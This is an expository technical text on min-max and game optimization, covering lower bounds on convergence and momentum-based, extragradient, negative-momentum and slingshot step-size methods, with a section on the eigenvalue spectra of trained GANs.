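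Neither bound implies the other. With μ₁ = μ₂ = 1, L₁ = L₂ = 1,000, L₁₂ = 10 and μ₁₂ = 0, the square root above is about 46 and the κ of Ibrahim and colleagues is about 10, so the first bound is much stronger. But the first bound does not depend on μ₁₂. If the curvatures shrink towards 0 while the singular values stay between 1 and 10, the square root grows without limit and κ stays near 10. The first bound still holds for the class as a whole, which includes games with weaker interactions, but it need not apply to games known to have μ₁₂ = 1.

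In the conclusion of the lower-bounds paper, Ibrahim and colleagues write that two later methods match Theorem 3 on smooth games that are strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. The papers on those methods establish a narrower match.

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) gives an algorithm that needs √(κ₁κ₂) gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Here κ₁ = L/μ₁, κ₂ = L/μ₂, and L is a single smoothness constant for the whole objective. For κ₁ = 10,000 and κ₂ = 100, that is of order 1,000, while the best earlier guarantees were of order 10,000. But √(κ₁κ₂) equals L/√(μ₁μ₂), which is the κ of the naive bound with L in place of L₁₂.

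Fallah, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2020), in *An Optimal Multistage Stochastic Gradient Method for Minimax Problems*, run optimistic gradient with noisy gradients, in stages with decreasing step sizes. After n steps, the error from the starting point falls like exp(−n/κ), up to a constant in the exponent, and the error from noise falls like 1/n. Here κ = L/μ, where L is the largest smoothness constant of any block and μ is the smaller of the two curvatures.

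Neither result involves μ₁₂. Together they show that the naive bound is tight, up to constants or logarithms, for classes that put no lower limit on the interaction. They don't show that any method can achieve the smaller κ of Theorem 3 on games with both curvature and a known positive μ₁₂. For purely bilinear games, the acceleration paper gives a matching method.

Ibrahim and colleagues also left open when linear convergence is possible without curvature for both players. Kovalev and Borodich (2024), in *On Linear Convergence in Smooth Convex-Concave Bilinearly-Coupled Saddle-Point Optimization*, answer this for objectives of the form f(x) + yᵀBx − g(y), with f and g convex and smooth. When B is square, the condition is that two numbers are positive:

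δ₁ = μ₁ + μ₁₂²/L₂ and δ₂ = μ₂ + μ₁₂²/L₁.

Roughly, a player whose loss lacks curvature can gain it through the interaction with the other player, and gains more if the other player's own loss is flatter. In the game 0.1x² + xy, the second player has no curvature, but δ₂ = 1/0.2 = 5, so a linear rate is possible. Kovalev and Borodich prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient. They also give separate lower bounds for evaluations of each gradient and for multiplications by B, and an algorithm that meets all of these bounds at once by skipping unnecessary operations.

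### Bounds from the update rule

The second technique in the lower-bounds paper studies the method's update instead of a chain of coordinates. It works for any number of players and in finite dimension. Yossi Arjevani and colleagues had developed it for minimization under the name p-SCLI, for p-stationary canonical linear iterative methods, and Ibrahim and colleagues extend it to n players as p-SCLI-n. On a quadratic game, such a method computes each new point from the last p points:

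ω_t = C₀(A)ω_{t−p} + … + C_{p−1}(A)ω_{t−1} + N(A)b.

The coefficient matrices C_i and the inversion matrix N may depend on A but not on earlier points. They may be random, so the class includes some stochastic methods, but a single change of basis must make all the expected C_i triangular. The gradient method has p = 1, C₀ = I − ηA and N = −ηI, and momentum has p = 2.

Proposition 7 applies when the expected N(A) is a number ν times the identity, the method converges to the solution, and A has no zero eigenvalue. It states that

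ρ ≥ (κ^{1/p} − 1)/(κ^{1/p} + 1), with κ = max|λ| / min|λ|.

A short calculation shows where this comes from. Along the direction of an eigenvalue λ, the error follows a recurrence with p roots z₁, …, z_p, none larger in absolute value than ρ. The solution must be a fixed point of the update, which forces the product (1 − z₁)⋯(1 − z_p) to equal −νλ. Each factor has absolute value between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ, so

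(1 − ρ)ᵖ ≤ |ν||λ| ≤ (1 + ρ)ᵖ.

Applying the left inequality to the smallest |λ| and the right one to the largest, then dividing, cancels the unknown ν. This shows that κ is at most ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))ᵖ, which rearranges to the bound.

This κ can include the largest curvatures that Theorem 3 missed. For two players with equally many parameters and a strong enough interaction, the authors construct a game with

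κ² = (L₁L₂ + L₁₂²)/(μ₁μ₂ + μ₁₂²).

The calculation also shows that the technique works only when ν is the same number for every eigenvalue. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, since a method with N(A) = −A⁻¹ and no other terms would reach the solution in one step. But this restriction excludes extragradient, whose inversion matrix is −η(I − ηA), and methods that give each player its own step size. Readers may assume that the bound covers extragradient because Ibrahim and colleagues classify it as a 1-SCLI-n method.

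For p above 1 the bound may be loose. On a bilinear game with κ = 10 and p = 2, it allows a rate of 0.52, far below the 0.818 from the domino argument. The authors explain that Proposition 7 must hold for every quadratic game, including games in which the players don't interact and each one solves an ordinary minimization problem. Momentum achieves the rate with √κ in those games, so the proof cannot rule that rate out without using the structure of harder games.

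The bound also depends only on the eigenvalues' absolute values, not their angles. In the game (ε/2)(x² − y²) + xy with ε = 0.01, both eigenvalues have the same absolute value, so κ = 1 and the bound is ρ ≥ 0. On that game, the gradient method at best multiplies the squared error by 0.9999 per step.

### No acceleration for strongly monotone games

To take the angles into account, Azizian and colleagues start in the acceleration paper from the whole set of possible eigenvalues. Let the spectral shape K be a set in the complex plane that contains all Jacobian eigenvalues of a family of games. After t evaluations of v, the worst error factor over the family for a method with polynomial p_t is at least the maximum of |p_t(λ)| over K. The asymptotic convergence factor, which Michael Eiermann and Wilhelm Niethammer introduced in 1983, is the best average factor per evaluation that any choice of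 polynomials can achieve:

ρ(K) = inf over t ≥ 1 of min over p_t of max over λ in K of |p_t(λ)|^{1/t}.

For any method whose coefficients depend only on K, and for any number of steps t, there is a game in the family and a starting point for which the error after t steps is at least ρ(K)ᵗ times the initial error.

On the real segment [μ, L], the best polynomials are rescaled Chebyshev polynomials, and ρ(K) = (√L − √μ)/(√L + √μ). This is the accelerated rate of minimization. For bilinear games, K consists of two imaginary segments, and

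ρ(K) = √((σ_max − σ_min)/(σ_max + σ_min)).

With singular values from 1 to 10 this is 0.905 per evaluation, or 0.818 for two, in exact agreement with Theorem 3.

Now let K be a disc with center c > 0 and radius r < c. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but a disc with r > c contains 0, where every p_t equals 1, and then no method could converge.) The polynomial (1 − λ/c)ᵗ, which belongs to the gradient method with step size 1/c, has maximum (r/c)ᵗ on the disc. No other polynomial does better. For any p_t, the function p_t(λ)/(λ − c)ᵗ has no poles outside the disc and stays bounded at infinity, so its absolute value there cannot exceed its maximum on the circle. At λ = 0 this gives

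1/cᵗ ≤ max|p_t| / rᵗ,

and therefore max|p_t| ≥ (r/c)ᵗ.

The disc with center (L + μ)/2 and radius (L − μ)/2 fits inside the region of possible eigenvalues for strongly monotone games, where Re λ ≥ μ and |λ| ≤ L, and a method that handles the region must also handle the disc. So the rate on strongly monotone games is at least

(L − μ)/(L + μ) = 1 − 2μ/(L + μ).

For any first-order method of this kind, the number of evaluations must grow in proportion to L/μ rather than √(L/μ). For L/μ = 100, a tenfold reduction takes at least 115 evaluations, compared with about 11 at the accelerated rate for minimization. Extragradient already takes a number of steps proportional to L/μ, so only the constant can be improved. The gradient method is optimal on the disc but not on the whole region, which also contains eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis.

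### Treating the players differently

The disc leaves out much of the region, including those nearly imaginary eigenvalues. In November 2025, Shugart and Altschuler replaced it with a half-disc that has center μ and radius L − μ and lies on or to the right of the vertical line through μ. The argument stays the same, with (λ − c)/r replaced by a conformal map, an angle-preserving map that takes the outside of the half-disc to the outside of the unit disc. With κ = L/μ and T evaluations, the error relative to the start is at least

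exp(−0.77T/κ)

when κ is large, where 0.77 stands for 4/(3√3). The full disc gives only about exp(−2T/κ), and Shugart and Altschuler quote the same figure for the naive bound of Ibrahim and colleagues.

This lower bound holds for methods that treat both players alike. Such methods also solve variational inequalities, which for unconstrained parameters means finding a zero of v without using information about which parameters belong to which player. In a min-max problem, that information is available, so a method can give the two players step sizes of opposite sign and follow the gradient of the objective f instead of v. Convergence then depends on the Hessian of f. The Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real, and they lie between μ and L or between −L and −μ. A polynomial can be smaller on these two segments than on a half-disc. The slingshot step-size schedule, explained in the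 next section, uses this to reach about exp(−T/κ) on quadratic games.

Min-max problems are therefore strictly easier than the corresponding variational inequalities, at least for quadratic objectives, but the gap is modest. At κ = 100, reducing the error a millionfold takes about 1,450 evaluations with slingshot steps and at least about 1,780 with any method that treats the players alike. For a tenfold reduction, both figures are about 300, because the exact slingshot guarantee is close to 2·exp(−T/κ) and the factor of 2 still matters when the reduction is this small.

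The earlier lower bound of exp(−2T/κ) is weaker than the domino argument allows for methods that evaluate v once per step, because it lets a step include two evaluations. With one evaluation per step and simultaneous moves, each player gains a new coordinate only every second step, as a table in the appendix by Ibrahim and colleagues shows. The same hard game then gives a lower bound of about exp(−T/κ), even when the players use different step sizes. To leading order, slingshot steps are as fast as any method in that class can be. The half-disc was needed to show that methods that treat the players alike are slower.

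Shugart and Altschuler also cover adaptive methods, which choose their coefficients in response to what they observe. The hard game in the earlier spectral argument depends on the method's polynomial, which an adaptive method could change when run on that game. For each T, Shugart and Altschuler instead find a probability distribution over eigenvalues on which every polynomial of degree T does badly on average. They then build one game with those eigenvalues and a starting error weighted by the probabilities, which gives a bound with the same constant, 0.77.

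Without strong monotonicity (μ = 0), the gap is wider. The natural measure of progress is then the size of the gradient, since the distance to a solution may shrink arbitrarily slowly in flat directions. Slingshot steps reduce the gradient to L/(T + 1) times the initial distance, which exactly matches a known lower bound for all first-order methods. Methods that treat the players alike cannot get below about 2.6L/T times that distance.

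## Acceleration from the shape of the spectrum

Momentum speeds up minimization because the eigenvalues lie on a segment of the positive real axis. In a game they usually don't, and momentum gives no speedup when they range over a disc. But a method can apply momentum to another field built from v, as long as that field is zero at the same solution. The eigenvalues of the new field are a function of the old ones. In the acceleration paper, Azizian and colleagues look for functions that move the eigenvalues onto, or close to, a segment of the positive real axis.

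### Turning a bilinear game into minimization

For bilinear games, the right field is a difference of two values of v:

u(ω) = [v(ω − ηv(ω)) − v(ω)]/η.

If v(ω) = A(ω − ω*), then u(ω) = −A²(ω − ω*) for any η. Each eigenvalue λ of A becomes −λ², so iσ and −iσ both become σ². In the xy game, u = (x, y), so a step against u goes straight towards the solution. With η = 1, one such step is the two-evaluation method that solved the xy game exactly. On any bilinear game, u is the gradient of ½‖v‖², so running momentum on u is the same as using momentum to minimize a convex quadratic whose curvatures lie between σ_min² and σ_max².

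With step size α and momentum β, the error along an eigenvalue s of u follows a recurrence whose two roots solve

z² − (1 + β − αs)z + β = 0.

Proposition 4 sets √α = 2/(σ_max + σ_min) and √β = (σ_max − σ_min)/(σ_max + σ_min). For every s between σ_min² and σ_max², the roots are complex conjugates, except at the two endpoints, where they are equal. Their product is β, so each has absolute value √β, and the error shrinks at that rate in every direction. Each step uses two evaluations of v, so the rate per evaluation is the square root of √β. This matches the lower bound for bilinear games (Proposition 5), so no first-order method has a better asymptotic rate.

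With singular values from 1 to 10, √β is 9/11. Ignoring constants, cutting the error a millionfold takes 69 steps, or about 138 evaluations. For extragradient with equal step sizes, the squared error factor along σ is 1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴. The best η makes this factor equal at σ = 1 and σ = 10, which gives η² = 1/101 and a squared factor of 0.9902. The same reduction takes about 2,800 steps, or 5,610 evaluations.

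The difference method depends heavily on the eigenvalues being imaginary. For a given α and β, momentum converges exactly when the eigenvalues of its field lie inside a certain ellipse in the right half-plane that touches the imaginary axis only at 0. The real part of −λ² is (Im λ)² − (Re λ)², which is negative when λ is closer in angle to the real axis than to the imaginary axis. A single such eigenvalue of v therefore makes the method diverge.

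### How much rotation momentum tolerates

Proposition 6 asks how far the eigenvalues can stray from the real segment [μ, L] before acceleration is lost. It considers an ellipse that spans the segment and rises to a height ε above its middle. Momentum is optimal on this ellipse, with rate

ρ = [(L + μ)/2 − √(ε² + μL)] / [(L − μ)/2 − ε],

as long as the ellipse is not a disc. The threshold comes from the square root. When ε is much smaller than √(μL), the μL term dominates and the rate is about 1 − 2√(μ/L), as in minimization. At ε = √(μL) the rate is about 1 − 0.83√(μ/L), so the number of steps still grows like √(L/μ). For much larger ε it is about 1 − μ/ε, and the acceleration gradually disappears. With μ = 1 and L = 10,000, the formula gives:

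| Half-height ε | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|
| 0 (real segment) | 115 |
| 100, which is √(μL) | 278 |
| 1,000 | 2,310 |
| 4,999.5 (disc) | 11,500 |

The height at which acceleration starts to fade is only 1% of L, so the ellipse has to be very thin.

The same analysis gives the sign of the best momentum. It is positive for an ellipse that is wider than it is tall, zero for a disc, and negative for an ellipse that is taller than it is wide.

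### Momentum on extragradient and consensus optimization

Extragradient moves along the field v(ω − ηv(ω)), which turns each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian of v into λ − ηλ². On a bilinear game, ±iσ becomes ησ² ± iσ. These new eigenvalues lie on a parabola, which a larger η stretches along the real axis without making it taller. In Proposition 7, η is large enough for the parabola to fit inside an ellipse at the threshold of Proposition 6. Adding momentum then gives a rate of about 1 − 0.41σ_min/σ_max per step, so the number of steps grows like σ_max/σ_min instead of its square.

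This requires two different step sizes. The trial step size η is about 1/σ_min and the update's step size α is about 2σ_min/σ_max², so η/α grows like (σ_max/σ_min)². The η printed in the proof is too small by a factor of √2, which changes the constants but not this growth. With singular values from 1 to 10, η is about 1.0, α is about 0.0175, and a millionfold reduction takes about 670 evaluations. That is an eighth as many as plain extragradient needs, but nearly five times as many as the difference method needs.

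The convergence guarantees are also local, holding only for starting points within some distance of the solution that the theorem doesn't specify. This is a concern in nonlinear games because a long trial step can land well outside the region where the linear approximation holds. At η = 1 and σ = 10, the trial point is ten times as far from the current point as the solution is.

Proposition 8 gives a convergence rate for consensus optimization with momentum. Consensus optimization follows v plus τ times the gradient of ½‖v‖². The Jacobian of this field at the solution is A + τAᵀA. The second term is symmetric, so a large τ brings the eigenvalues close to the real axis. If the singular values of A lie between γ and L, setting τ = L/γ² keeps each imaginary part below γ/L times the real part, and the eigenvalues fit inside an ellipse thin enough for acceleration. The rate is about 1 − 0.41γ/L,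 so the number of steps grows like L/γ. Without momentum, the guaranteed bound on the number of steps grows like (L/γ)².

A single method therefore achieves the best possible order for first-order methods on both bilinear games and general strongly monotone games. Each step requires a product with the Jacobian's transpose, so it is not a first-order method. On pure minimization it is slower than ordinary momentum, which takes only order √(L/μ) steps.

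All of these methods require knowing the spectrum's shape in advance. When the shape is unknown, Azizian and colleagues point to Anderson acceleration, which computes a good combination of past points during the run. It avoids tuning but is subject to a similar lower bound on strongly monotone games until the number of steps reaches the dimension.

### Which spectra suit momentum extragradient

Kim, Gidel and colleagues, in *When is Momentum Extragradient Optimal?*, an extension of their 2022 workshop paper, start from the method and ask which sets of eigenvalues suit it. With momentum m and trial step size γ, the method works best where λ(1 − γλ) is real and lies in a certain interval. Completing the square gives

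λ(1 − γλ) = 1/(4γ) − γ(λ − 1/(2γ))².

This is real when λ is on the real axis or on the vertical line through 1/(2γ). Depending on the parameters, the favorable eigenvalues form one of three shapes:

- two real intervals of equal length, as in a minimization problem with a gap in its curvatures;
- a cross, made of a real segment [μ, L] and a vertical segment through its midpoint;
- two vertical segments c ± iσ, with σ between a and b, as in a bilinear game where every direction has the same added curvature c.

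For each shape, they derive the best parameters and a rate of m^{1/4} per evaluation. On the cross, the number of evaluations grows like √(L/μ) as long as the vertical segment is not much longer than the real one. Momentum on v itself would lose its acceleration there, because the vertical segment extends far above √(μL).

For the vertical segments, the rate per step is

[√(c² + b²) − √(c² + a²)] / [√(c² + b²) + √(c² + a²)].

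With a = 1, b = 10 and c = 1, a millionfold reduction takes about 98 evaluations, compared with 138 without curvature. As c goes to 0, the best trial step size grows without bound while the update's step size goes to 0. In the limit, the method becomes the difference method of Proposition 4.

The paper's experiments use quadratic games with 200 parameters, μ = 1, L = 200, and eigenvalues that form a cross about as tall as it is wide. By the formulas, reducing the error tenfold takes about 23 evaluations with momentum extragradient and about 230 with the gradient method at its best step size. Kim and colleagues set momentum extragradient's parameters from the theory and tuned the gradient method, ordinary momentum and extragradient by grid search. Momentum extragradient was clearly the fastest. On a second game, whose eigenvalues only roughly formed a cross, it needed more steps but was still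 the fastest.

Ordinary momentum was slightly slower than the gradient method, which is momentum with β = 0. This was possible because the grid only included values of β from 0.01 to 0.99. The result is unsurprising, since this cross fits inside a disc, for which the best β is 0. The experiment doesn't test negative momentum.

### Negative momentum, from 2018 to 2026

The best momentum for extragradient is positive in all three cases, but for the gradient method on games with strong rotation it is often negative. Gidel and colleagues noticed that GAN papers had been using smaller and smaller momentum values over time, and asked whether values below zero would be even better. A negative β subtracts part of the last displacement, which damps oscillation. They proved that if an eigenvalue λ has an imaginary part at least as large as its real part, a small negative β speeds up convergence along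 it at any step size from Re(1/λ) to 2 Re(1/λ). The gradient method's best step size lies in this range.

On bilinear games, negative momentum converges only if the players alternate, so that the second responds to the first player's new parameters. When they move simultaneously, the eigenvalues for which momentum converges fill an ellipse that touches the imaginary axis only at 0, and a negative β makes this ellipse taller without moving it across the axis. Alternating without momentum only keeps the error bounded, but with β = −1/2 for the first player and 0 for the second, the error converges linearly.

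For small step sizes, the theorem gives a squared error factor of 1 − η²σ_min²/4, which slightly overstates the speed of convergence. The paper's own characteristic polynomial gives about 1 − 2η²σ_min²/9. With singular values from 1 to 10 and η = 0.1, the largest step size the theorem allows, a millionfold reduction takes about 12,400 evaluations. Negative momentum prevents divergence here but doesn't accelerate convergence.

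They also trained GANs on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, using alternating steps and the original min-max loss, which is known to be hard to train with. They kept the generator's momentum at 0.5 and varied the discriminator's momentum and step size. Negative discriminator momentum generally gave better samples and higher inception scores, which measure image quality and variety using a separate classifier. The paper presents these results as grids of scores and sample images, without summary statistics or error bars.

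These experiments are weak evidence for the theory. The generator kept a positive momentum, and the paper's explanation is that negative momentum slows the discriminator, which gives the generator more useful gradients. A simpler way of slowing the discriminator might help for the same reason.

Later work by Zhang and Wang seemed to show that negative momentum can't match extragradient on strongly monotone min-max games. They argued that negative momentum needs at least order κ^1.5 steps, where κ = L/μ, while extragradient needs only order κ and the gradient method needs order κ². At κ = 100, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 steps for negative momentum, 100 for extragradient and 10,000 for the gradient method.

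The lower bound covers only simultaneous updates, as Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, point out. In April 2026 they proved that alternating updates avoid it. Their theorems assume an unconstrained objective f(x, y) that is convex in x and concave in y, has a saddle point, and has a gradient that changes by at most L times the change in the parameters. Both players use η = 1/(5L) and β = −1/2. From any starting point z₀:

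- The average of ‖∇f‖² over the first T points is at most 300L²‖z₀ − z*‖²/T.
- If f is also μ-strongly convex in x and μ-strongly concave in y, then ‖z_T − z*‖² ≤ 6(1 − μ/(5L))ᵀ‖z₀ − z*‖².

The first result is the earliest global convergence guarantee for negative momentum on general convex-concave games. The second reduces the number of steps to order κ, which is optimal. At κ = 100, it guarantees a tenfold reduction within about 3,200 steps, each of which requires as much computation as one evaluation of v. The standard guarantee for extragradient is about equally strong, at about 3,700 evaluations.

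The proof shows that a quadratic function of the error, the gradient and the last displacement decreases with every full step. Shugart and colleagues used semidefinite programming to search for this function and then verified the proof symbolically. The monotonicity of v was too weak for the argument, so they needed inequalities that use convexity and concavity separately, some at points the method never visits.

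### Acceleration with step sizes alone

Shugart and Altschuler's slingshot step sizes achieve the optimal rate on bilinear games without momentum. In each pair of steps, the players use step sizes h and −h and then swap them. On a bilinear game, the pair amounts to one gradient step of size h² on ½‖v‖². Like the difference method, this turns the game into the problem of minimizing ½‖v‖², and h must then be chosen well for each pair.

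A 1953 result on quadratic minimization implies that, for T pairs of steps, the values 1/h² should be the T roots of the Chebyshev polynomial on [σ_min², σ_max²]. The error bound is then about 2(√β)ᵀ, with the same √β as above. With singular values from 1 to 10, this bound, including the factor of 2, guarantees a millionfold reduction after 73 pairs, or 146 evaluations. The paper also proves that no first-order method can guarantee a smaller error after the same number of steps, even if it treats the players differently.

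One has to fix T in advance, and single steps can greatly increase the error. A pair with h close to 1 multiplies the error along σ = 10 by about −99, and other pairs have to undo this. The order of the pairs matters on a computer, though not in exact arithmetic, and the paper proposes an ordering that keeps the errors under control.

This schedule can fail completely when v is not linear. Let H(x) be x²/2 for |x| ≤ 1 and |x| − ½ beyond that, and consider min over x, max over y of H(x) − H(y). The solution is the origin. At (10, 10) both gradients have constant size, so with moderate step sizes each player's forward and backward steps cancel, and the players return to (10, 10) after every pair of steps.

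For nonlinear games, Shugart and Altschuler use a schedule whose steps don't fully cancel. One player steps forward by h and then rests, while the other steps backward by h and then forward by h. A coin flip decides which player does which. On average, a pair of steps combines an ordinary gradient step of size h/2 with a small step that reduces ½‖v‖². They prove that this schedule converges globally on smooth convex-concave games and takes on the order of κ steps on strongly monotone ones. These guarantees have the same order as extragradient's, so the improvement over extragradient is limited to games with linear v.

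### The spectra of trained GANs

How useful these methods are for GANs depends on where the eigenvalues of real GANs lie. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* measured them in trained networks. Kim and colleagues cite its plots as evidence that the eigenvalues do not stay on the imaginary axis, and suggest that some of the observed spectra may be closer to a cross.

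If so, the method that is optimal for bilinear games is a poor choice for GANs, because it diverges if even one eigenvalue is real and nonzero. Momentum extragradient with parameters chosen for a cross-shaped spectrum is a better candidate. But the suggestion rests on a visual resemblance, which is not enough to choose the parameters, because they also depend on μ, often a tiny fraction of L. Azizian and colleagues left finding shapes that fit the spectra of GANs to future work. The crosses in the experiments by Kim and colleagues came from quadratic games built to have them.
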